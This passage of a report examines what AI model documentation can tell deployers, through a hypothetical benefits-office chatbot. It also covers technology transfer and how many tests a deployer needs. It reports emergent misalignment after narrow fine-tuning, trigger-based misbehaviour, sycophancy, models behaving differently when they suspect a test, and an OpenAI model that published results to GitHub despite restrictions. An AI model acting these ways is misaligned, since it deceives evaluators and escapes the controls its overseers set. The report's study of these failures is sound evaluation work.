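The cause was also hard to identify afterwards. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more flattering. One of them rewarded the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives) that had unintended effects. Both explanations may be partly right. A deployer that writes its own system message would avoid a fault in OpenAI's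 message, but not one that training had put into the weights.

Developers can deal with unrecorded knowledge by asking for it and then building tests from it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let staff impressions block a release even when the measurements look good, and publish known limitations even for smaller updates. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever approves an AI system should also write down what they don't understand and anything that makes them uneasy, because unease can help find gaps in a safety argument. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company, but have not yet checked whether their tests reveal how well a real decision-maker understands a system.

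Barrett and colleagues also warn that a system card may no longer prove that anyone at the developer understands the model, because staff work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to produce these documents. They think customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently supply. This would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe under stated conditions, and a deployer could build its own argument on top of it.

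### Behaviour that depends on earlier steps

If every message from a claimant were one of only five types, a conversation with ten such messages could take 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, different courses. A developer can test a sample of these but cannot describe each one, and real messages vary much more than this.

Longer conversations can make models much less reliable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks that simulated users either described fully in one message or revealed gradually over several. Across six types of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the details came gradually. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The models often made assumptions early, offered an answer too soon and then relied on it even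 after the user supplied more information.

A benefits chatbot could easily make this mistake. A claimant might say at first that she lost her job, and not mention until four messages later that she resigned. If the chatbot has already told her that she qualifies, it may stick to that answer. A test that put all the facts in one question would not catch the mistake.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough but misread what users mean, and they reduced the drop by adding a step that rewrote users' messages as explicit instructions. If they are right, part of the failure rate depends on how a particular group of users expresses itself, which a developer cannot know. The finding also suggests that the office's chatbot could reduce failures by listing the facts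 it has understood and asking the claimant to confirm them before it answers.

An AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, has a similar problem. If each step has the same chance of going wrong and the errors are independent, then:

> chance of getting every step right = (1 − error rate per step)<sup>number of steps</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent would get through 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this the textbook picture. If it were accurate, a developer could publish one error rate and deployers could calculate the chance of completing a task of any length without a mistake.

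In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, focusing on failures in which one early error affects many later steps. An agent that opens the wrong claimant's file at step 3 may do everything afterwards correctly and still produce a harmful result, even though its error rate per step is low.

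Agents can also lose their safety instructions during a long task. Many systems summarise a long history to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* explains that a summary designed to keep what the task needs can drop a rule that hasn't yet come up. The office might tell an agent at the start never to close a claim without a caseworker's approval. If the first claim to close appears at step 150, the rule may no longer be in the text the model receives.

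Test results at one conversation length are a poor guide to results at another. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios, in which another AI tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, with limits of four and ten exchanges. With the longer limit, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0% for failures caused by an accumulation of errors, but stayed at 62.9% for failures in which the agent drifts from its objective. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, since these rates come from deliberate provocation. But because the effect of length depends on the type of failure, a deployer cannot apply one correction for length to every published score.

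For this kind of behaviour, a document can usefully state how results change with length and how long the longest test was. The deployer has to do the rest while the system is running. It can limit the length of a task, require approval before actions that are hard to undo, and monitor the whole sequence as well as single actions. For example, the office could pass a conversation to a caseworker after 15 messages.

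### Behaviour nobody knew about at release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Nine months later, researchers reported that a small amount of extra training on one narrow task could make it give disturbing answers on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained the model on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that no comment pointed out. They expected it to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time, but it also recommended violence and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

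The retrained model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and the original never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the training answers matters more than the code itself. The finding surprised researchers in the field, so it would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for leaving it out of the model's documents.

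Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They could avoid it in five of the seven training runs where it appeared by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on what they saw in a smaller model.

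*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. The score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the increase that was still possible. A model whose misbehaviour rose from 20% to 60% would score (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to size, though none of the eight had more than 70 billion weights. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and their training method may have reached too little of the Qwen model to change its behaviour.

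Small details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once, but that the length of the answers explained much of this effect. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models again tended to cycle between misbehaviour and recovery.

The benefits office probably takes little risk by training a model on its caseworkers' past replies if most of those replies are correct. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. They also caution that their questions may not predict harm in practice. But the office could not have found any of this in the documents that came with a model in 2024, and even now it could not learn from the research how a particular model will react to the office's data.

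Models can surprise their own developers too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, staff told it to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on the website GitHub. The model followed those instead and published its work, despite restrictions meant to prevent this. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method.

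Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so tests designed around those models had missed the problem. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It gives no rates, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

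If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. The benefits office, which handles 10,000 conversations a month, would have about a 63% chance of encountering it in the first month. Developers can't document a fault that nobody has seen, so the office needs to limit the damage when one appears. It could offer the chatbot to a few hundred claimants first, read a sample of the conversations and make sure it can switch the chatbot off. It also needs a way for the developer to tell it about faults that other deployers find.

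### Models that recognise a test

A written test result is useful only if the model behaves in deployment roughly as it did in the test. A model that can tell testing from deployment may behave differently in each. For example, training might have taught it to be more careful in situations that resemble a test than in others.

In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox much less often than the previous version. But it also said unusually often that it suspected a test, so some of the improvement could be a reaction to being tested. The published percentages aren't enough to work out how much.

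A calculation with invented figures shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not, and that it suspects a test in 80% of the developer's test runs:

> (0.80 × 1%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 2.8%

The model card would correctly report 2.8%, but the rate would be close to 10% in ordinary use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test. If a second model had the same rates with and without suspicion of a test, but suspected one in only 20% of runs, its card would report 8.2%. A deployer comparing the cards would choose the first model, although both would behave equally badly in deployment.

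Real models may differ less than this. A model that mentions a possible test may behave as it would have otherwise, and one that recognises a test may not mention it. But experiments on narrow training show that misbehaviour can depend on context. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three common fixes reduced misbehaviour but left some of it in particular contexts, including harmless ones. Those models could pass a standard test that did not include those contexts.

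Developers could make their results more informative by reporting how often the model voiced suspicion and giving separate failure rates for the runs in which it did. Tests built from real use would also help. The benefits office could draw on its past enquiries, which probably look less like a test than an invented scenario would, though its best evidence would still come from live conversations.

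### How much more developers can write down

Documents may eventually cover much more of this behaviour, because researchers are getting better at testing models automatically and at predicting the effects of training. Developers also publish specifications of how they want a model to behave.

Automated testing has advanced the most. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses, too many for people to read in a reasonable time. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* generates its scenarios automatically and uses an AI model to judge the results. Automation makes it practical to sample many more conversations and agent runs, and so to publish failure rates by task length and type.

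Broader tests also detect changes that a short test misses. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the models scored zero on the eight original questions but showed more discrimination. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one kind of misbehaviour.

Automated tests have two weaknesses that more computing power will not remove. The AI models that judge the answers agree only moderately with people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge's scores with human scores for 200 responses and found a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The tests also measure only what somebody thought to include, which is why OpenAI's test results looked good before the sycophancy update. Tests work better once a fault is known, and OpenAI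 reports that improving its model's scores on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, might give earlier warning. Li and colleagues argue that broad misbehaviour after narrow training is predictable. Before training, they ran the training examples and 822 other prompts through the model and compared the internal numbers it produced. The closer a prompt's numbers were to the average for the training examples, the worse the model's answer to that prompt tended to be after training. The correlation was strong, averaging −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could use a model's internal state before training to predict how well it would behave afterwards.

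This could eventually help a deployer that fine-tunes an open-weight model see which questions to test most carefully. But Li and colleagues calculated their correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. They also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and nobody has shown that the method would have revealed the effect before Betley and colleagues came across it. Li and colleagues also found that an internal pattern linked to misbehaviour in one retrained model did not carry over to another, and removing it there made the misbehaviour worse, which is evidence against a simple warning signal. The method is still a research tool, and the office's two engineers could not rely on it.

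OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, sets out how the company wants its models to respond, but they don't always respond that way. In April 2025, an update made one of its models sycophantic, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. Agreement with the specification was only one of several things that OpenAI considered when it decided which answers to reward in training. Another was whether users liked an answer, and the changes OpenAI made for the update gave too much weight to their approval.

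A published specification therefore states what the developer intends. It still helps a deployer settle whether odd behaviour is a fault worth reporting or a deliberate choice. If the benefits chatbot gives in to a claimant who is wrong, the office can point to the rule against sycophancy and ask for a correction, but the office should not assume that the chatbot will follow the rule.

To turn the specification into a description of what the model does, a developer would have to publish how often each version follows each important rule, and under what conditions. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong tests have to back them up. It said it had extensive tests of how its models rank conflicting instructions and protect privacy, but was less confident about other areas. For the rule against sycophancy, the office would want to know how often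 the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and whether that rate changes after the tenth message.

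## What research on technology transfer found

Researchers have studied how much of the necessary know-how people can get from documents when they copy a technology. They looked at lasers, factories and office procedures, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. But they recorded whether people managed to use what they had received, which researchers studying model cards have seldom done.

### Tacit knowledge

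The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, according to Collins (2001). Polanyi argued in 1958 that skilled people follow rules "which are not known as such to the person following them". Von Hippel (1994) quotes this passage in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* and gives the example of swimmers, few of whom could tell a beginner that they stay afloat partly by never completely emptying their lungs. Polanyi concluded that such skills pass only by example, from master to apprentice.

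The swimming example also suggests an objection, because somebody worked out the rule and it fits in one sentence. A beginner who read it would know what to practise, though they would still need to practise.

### The TEA laser

The best-known study of whether documents are enough is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

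In the summer of 1971 Collins identified seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. He then checked grant applications and the scientific literature and sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, but found no more. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't.

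Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had unpublished reports as well as articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped 12 such transfers of knowledge, and in four of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for a long period.

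In a Q&A with *Physics Today*, Collins later explained one reason for the failures. A large capacitor had to sit close to the top electrode, because a long lead between them would stop the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the metal frame that held the capacitor in place. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy part on the bench, making the lead too long.

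People had deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. Collins found that the early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

In other cases the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group that followed this advice could not make the electrodes at all, and may have lost six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister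 rail.

Personal contact often failed too. Many laboratories needed several visits, and one group gave up after building what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser. Two people described trying and failing to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. These two cases are weak evidence, but every laboratory that successfully passed on the knowledge had a working laser.

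Collins admitted that he had picked a favourable case. The field was new, so the scientists had not learned its skills as students, and the work was experimental, which made those skills easier to see. He did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser from documents. A British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so a skilled group could get a long way by itself.

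The study also provides little evidence about what a very good document could have achieved. One later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether the laser had worked.

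Collins later studied physicists who were slow to repeat a difficult measurement, and he put at least some of the delay down to missing tacit knowledge. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from the history of nuclear weapons that if a technology depends on skills people learn by practice, part of it can be lost when those people retire and nobody has taken over. The benefits office could lose knowledge in the same way if one of its two engineers left after a year of learning how the chatbot behaves.

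### The cost of moving know-how

Economists have often assumed that information costs very little to pass on. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, tested this by measuring the cost of transferring know-how between factories in different countries. Von Hippel reports that Teece studied 26 projects, in which transfer costs averaged 19% of total project costs and ranged from 2% to 59%.

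The figures exclude the knowledge contained in equipment, blueprints and technical specifications. They cover what else the new factory needed, such as quality control and ways of organising the work. But both sides cooperated fully, so the study cannot show how a factory would have done with the blueprints alone.

Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, investigated what makes transfers difficult even within one company. He studied 122 transfers of working methods, such as software development procedures, at eight companies that included Chevron and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. He analysed 271 questionnaires from the units that supplied a method, the units that received it and third parties, and calculated how much each of nine possible barriers contributed to the difficulty. A larger number means a larger contribution:

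| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity (the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge) | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the method works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organisation does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| The method is unproven | 0.09 |
| The recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
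| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient has trouble making new methods routine | −0.25 |

Szulanski concluded that a lack of knowledge mattered more than a lack of willingness in failed transfers, which managers usually blamed on jealousy, poor incentives or resistance to change. The negative number in the last row surprised him. He suggested that units that are good at keeping to a routine may also struggle to give up their old one.

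Only the top three results are reliable. The main calculation used 87 questionnaires because others were incomplete. When Szulanski repeated it with 142, the same three barriers ranked highest, but the order of the others changed. The design also favours his conclusion somewhat. The companies took part because they wanted to spread good methods, so motivation may have been unusually high, and abandoned transfers are mostly missing. The study measured which barriers accompanied difficult transfers, so it cannot prove that the barriers caused the difficulty.

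Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move to where someone needs it in a form they can use. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is too much of it, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, or because its owner charges for it.

He describes a study of 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked two to three hours' drive from the factory. They moved between their laboratory and the factory about twice per failure on average, and up to seven times. No single fact about the factory was hard to send, but the engineers could not tell which facts they needed until they had tried things out on site. Sending everything would have meant describing the entire factory.

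Scientists who copy each other's instruments have the same difficulty. One told an interviewer that a copy of a gravitational wave detector might fail because the original's maker forgot to mention that, when gluing a part, his technician always put a physics journal on top as a weight.

The benefits office would run into this if its chatbot kept giving wrong answers to parents who share custody. The cause might be the model, the office's instructions, an outdated page of rules or the way parents describe their arrangements. A developer's engineer would know the model better than anyone at the office, but would have to learn about the other three. Von Hippel's *Economics of Product Development by Users* describes this conflict in general terms. Sending a problem to specialists makes use of the skill they gain by solving it often, but solving it where it arises avoids the effort of transferring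 local information.

### Whether experts could have written it down

Some economists think that researchers have made too much of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much of what people call tacit could be written down but isn't worth the effort. The laser case gives some support to this view, since Collins could explain the problem with the capacitor in a few sentences once he knew about it.

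On this view, whether know-how gets codified (turned into documents or rules that others can follow) depends on the costs and benefits. Von Hippel points out that the owner of information has many times more reason to make it easy to use if many users need it. Chip manufacturers, for example, once designed each custom chip by exchanging prototypes with the customer. Later they put what they knew about their production process into design software, which let customers design the chips themselves.

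Suppose, using invented figures, that testing and documenting how a model behaves in long conversations would cost its developer $50,000 and save each deployer $500. The work would be worthwhile if more than 100 organisations used the model, and popular models have far more users than that. But the developer pays for the work while the deployers get the savings, and a developer that gives its model away cannot recover the money by raising the price. A new version may also replace the model within months. Developers may therefore leave useful information undocumented even when documenting it would be possible and worth the money overall.

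Collins argued in 1974 that some rules may be impossible to write down even in principle. His example was the letter x in algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation, but only to a pupil who already knows how to use a symbol. The pupil must know, for instance, that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it stands for one number throughout an equation but perhaps for a different number in the next. Trying to write out all such rules would mean listing every past use of x, and the pupil still could not learn from the list what to do in a new case.

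This is a good argument that every document relies on skills it does not contain, but it does not show that deployers lack those skills. Both of the office's engineers can certainly use x. In practice, a document's usefulness depends on whether the reader has the background that the writer assumed. If a guide tells deployers to "send ambiguous cases to a human", an experienced caseworker can usually recognise an ambiguous claim, but the engineer writing the chatbot's instructions may not. A longer definition would cover the common cases, but some claimant would still describe a household that nobody had anticipated.

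Neither side has measured how much of what deployers need to know could be written down. Cowan and his co-authors are probably right about error rates, test settings and known faults, which developers could publish if they had enough reason to. Collins's argument applies better to judgement, such as deciding whether a test resembles the deployer's own use.

### Technologies that spread through documents

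Open-source software is the strongest counterexample to the laser case. Anyone can download the source code and instructions for a program such as the Linux operating system, and many people run it without ever speaking to its developers. The code is the product itself, unlike a drawing of a laser, and a computer follows it exactly. When something goes wrong, an error message often points to the cause. Users can also get help from experienced people without meeting them by searching public forums, where someone has usually had the same problem.

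Public code and documentation are more useful for running software than for judging whether it is safe. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers announced it in 2014. The code was public the whole time, and many organisations had installed it successfully.

Vaccine production is closer to laser-building because it depends on laboratory skill. In 2021 the World Health Organization and its partners set up a hub in South Africa to help manufacturers in poorer countries make mRNA vaccines. Moderna, which made one of the first such vaccines, did not share its methods. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, still produced a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine by early 2022, starting from a genetic sequence that other scientists had published.

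The hub shows that a technology can spread without its original maker's help, though making a laboratory batch falls far short of making an approved vaccine in bulk. Besides using documents, Afrigen worked with scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and got advice from specialists in other countries. A deployer that cannot reach a model's developer may therefore do nearly as well with help from someone else who has experience with similar models.

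### How far the comparison with AI holds

An open-weight model can be copied exactly, unlike a laser or a factory. If the file's fingerprint matches, the office has what the developer published. The office also does not have to build anything, so it is more like the one British laboratory in Collins's study that bought a finished TEA laser after failing to build its own. His main result is therefore no evidence against the office being able to run a model from documents, which many organisations already do. It would apply better to a company trying to train a frontier model from published papers.

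The office still needs the skill to operate the model and judge its answers. Failures are harder to notice than they were with the laser. A laser that did not work produced no beam, so the laboratories knew they needed help. A badly configured chatbot, such as one with the office's instructions in the wrong part of the chat template, still writes fluent answers, so the office might not realize it needs help.

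AI is easier in another respect, because experiments are faster. Machining the parts for an advanced TEA laser could take several weeks, whereas the office's engineers could change an instruction and rerun 1,000 test questions overnight. Trial and error can therefore replace some of the advice that the laboratories had to get in person, but only if the office has correct answers to compare with the chatbot's and somebody thinks of the right questions.

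Even successful builders did not know which details mattered, and the compressed models with weakened refusals show that this finding applies well to AI. A developer that wants to be completely open can still leave out the important detail because it does not know that the detail matters.

Teece's percentages do not carry over to AI models, because building a factory is expensive and copying a model costs almost nothing. If the office spent $20,000 on equipment and $30,000 worth of staff time on learning and testing, know-how would make up 60% of a total of only $50,000. Deployers would still need to budget for that staff time even when the model itself is free.

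Szulanski's results are harder to apply because the units he studied belonged to the same company and could ask each other questions, while most deployers have no relationship with the developer. If a distant relationship makes a transfer harder, having none is probably worse, but his data contain no such cases. His strongest result, on what the recipient already knows, is more likely to hold for AI because even a perfect copy of the weights doesn't train the people who use it.

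The middlemen's failure is a warning for anyone who advises deployers. A national agency guiding regional benefits offices would do better to run the models on real benefit questions than to summarise their system cards. An AI assistant that has read every document about a model is in much the same position as the middlemen, unless it can also test the office's own chatbot.

Von Hippel's point about local information needs the least adjustment to apply to AI models, because it does not depend on how easily the product can be copied. The caseworkers will still know more than the developer about how claimants describe their families, however good the documentation is.

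## What a deployer must already know and be able to test

What an organisation learns from a document depends a great deal on what its staff already know. The caseworkers' knowledge of claimants would help the benefits office check its chatbot's answers, but it would help much less with reading a system card.

### Absorptive capacity

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave this idea its name. The paper defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

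Some of their evidence came from psychology experiments. In one, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In another, almost all the students wrote new programs by adapting examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. The office's engineers would be in a similar position if they adapted sample instructions from a developer's website.

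An organisation must also get information to the people who can use it. Many research groups rely on a "gatekeeper", who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warned that this fails if the colleagues lack the background to understand the explanation. One of the office's engineers might read that a model gives in when users keep objecting, but would need a caseworker to explain which claimants tend to object and about what.

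They had already set out a mathematical model in *Innovation and Learning* (1989):

> firm's knowledge = own research + γ × (spillovers from other firms + public knowledge)

Spillovers are findings that leak out from competitors, and public knowledge comes from sources outside the industry, such as universities. The firm can use a share γ (gamma) of this outside knowledge. That share grows with the firm's own research, so research both produces new knowledge and helps the firm learn from others.

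Suppose, with invented figures, that there are no spillovers and that two organisations can each read 100 units of public knowledge, one with a γ of 0.05 and the other with a γ of 0.5. If public knowledge doubles to 200 units, the first organisation gains 5 units and the second gains 50. The first could also have gained 5 units from the original documents by raising its γ to 0.10. If both changes happened together, it would gain 15 units, more than the 10 it would get by adding the separate gains. Better documents therefore help a reader more if that reader is also becoming better prepared.

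For a deployer, public knowledge would include model cards and system cards. The benefits office does no research, but Cohen and Levinthal noted that firms also build absorptive capacity through production experience and staff training. The office's nearest equivalent is testing its own chatbot. An engineer who has watched the chatbot fail 20 questions knows better what to look for in a system card. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have measured γ for organisations that use AI.

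In the model, a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn. Learning is harder when the knowledge is complex, changes quickly or was not produced with the firm's needs in mind. All three are true of system cards. A firm's own research would not help it learn if anyone could understand the outside knowledge without special expertise. Two pages of plain advice written for benefits offices would be much closer to that kind of knowledge than a system card is.

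Cohen and Levinthal also described "lockout", in which a firm can fall behind permanently. A firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field may not recognise the signs that the field has become important, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. Similarly, an office that has never tested a model might see no reason to pay for testing. Hiring an expert later would help, but new technical staff take considerable time to become useful, partly because they have to learn how the organisation works.

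To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where learning is harder. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder to learn from than applied ones, because their findings are less targeted to a firm's needs. As they predicted, research spending rose more with the importance of basic science to an industry than with the importance of applied science. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, and they suggested that its rapid progress made it harder to keep up with. The study measured what firms spent, so it could not show how much they learned from outside.

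More than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the idea in its first 20 years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*. Reviewers have complained that the number of studies grew faster than reliable knowledge about the subject.

One difficulty is that many studies use research spending as a substitute for measuring absorptive capacity. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022), a study of firms in an economy catching up with richer ones, found that established firms that did no research of their own still gained from other firms' knowledge. They even gained from knowledge outside their industry, while firms that did research apparently did not.

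The study concludes that these firms must have built absorptive capacity in some other way. That may be true, but if the theory assumes that any firm that learns from outside already had the capacity to do so, no result could count against it. The finding is still encouraging for the benefits office, since it suggests that an organisation can learn from others without a research department. Szulanski's study of transfers within companies supports the general idea more strongly, because he asked directly about recipients' ability and found that a lack of it was the largest barrier.

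### How many tests a deployer needs

The office would test the chatbot mainly to find out whether it is safe enough, though testing would also teach staff about the model. The office needs more tests to rule out rarer failures.

If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* once that chance is no more than 5%, which requires:

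> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small failure rates, this is about 3/*p*. The table shows the effect on the office if a caseworker took five minutes to check each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Checking time | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 1 |

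One caseworker would need almost seven full weeks to check the roughly 3,000 answers in the third row. Even then, the office could not rule out a rate of seriously wrong answers just under 0.1%, which would affect about ten claimants a month. Checking the answers in the last row would take one person more than a year of working time.

Those hours assume that the chatbot passes every test. If the office accepts one failure, it needs about 4,700 tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. If it fixes the fault by changing the instructions, it has a new configuration and strictly should start again. It should also repeat at least some of the tests whenever the developer updates the model or the benefit rules change.

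The result holds only for questions like the ones in the test. If 10% of the 3,000 questions are in Spanish, the office has tested about 300 Spanish questions, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate among Spanish speakers but not a 0.1% rate. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their questions to cause a failure.

Small tests are still worth doing. A fault that affects 5% of conversations has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 59 tests, which a caseworker can check in less than a day. Many configuration mistakes affect at least that share of conversations. If the office had connected the chatbot to last year's rules, for example, it would probably find out within the first few dozen questions.

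The office can also reduce testing by letting the chatbot do less. If the chatbot gives only opening hours and lists of documents to bring, an error rate of 1% may be tolerable, and 299 tests would be enough. Caseworkers would then continue to decide who is eligible. For an office with little time, this is probably better than letting the chatbot answer everything after too small a test.

Whatever the office allows the chatbot to do, somebody first has to decide which mistakes would seriously harm a claimant, collect a fair sample of past enquiries and supply the correct answers. Caseworkers can do most of this without knowing anything about AI. The engineers have to test the same configuration claimants will use, and record it so that they can repeat the test.

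### Free tools and AI graders

The office can use existing testing software instead of writing its own. UK AISI, for example, gives away a program called Inspect, which sends a model a list of questions, then records and scores the answers. Two engineers could get such a tool working, and it would make repeat tests much easier.

Most of the 250 hours in the table are spent reading answers, so having another AI model grade them would save the most time. The grader gets the question, the chatbot's answer and usually a correct answer for comparison. It can work through 3,000 answers overnight, but it can pass wrong answers and flag correct ones.

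Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones (both figures are invented). Because the grader misses some wrong answers, the office needs about 3,750 tests instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 0.1%, the grader would flag about three wrong answers and 75 correct ones. A caseworker could check them all in about six and a half hours.

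This is a large saving, but the office has to measure how well its grader catches wrong answers. It could give the grader 100 answers that caseworkers know are wrong. If the grader caught 80, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. To be cautious, the office could assume 71% and run about 4,200 tests. If the office made up the wrong answers itself, they might be easier to spot than the chatbot's real mistakes, which would make the grader look better than it is.

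AI graders have known biases, such as favoring longer answers and text written by the same model. The grader in Li and colleagues' research agreed only moderately with people. Checking whether a deadline is correct should be easier than judging how harmful an answer is, as long as the grader is given the correct deadline.

Mistakes shared by the chatbot and the grader are a greater danger. If both learned an old benefit rule in training, the grader may approve every answer that relies on it. The errors would be concentrated in one type of question, and an average detection rate of 80% would not reveal them. A caseworker should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed. Checking 100 would take about eight hours and would probably reveal any common mistake of this kind.

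### What American hospitals test

Surveys of American hospitals provide the best large-scale evidence of whether deployers test what they buy. The surveys cover predictive models rather than frontier AI models, but the hospitals, like the benefits office, have to decide whether to check another organisation's product on their own cases.

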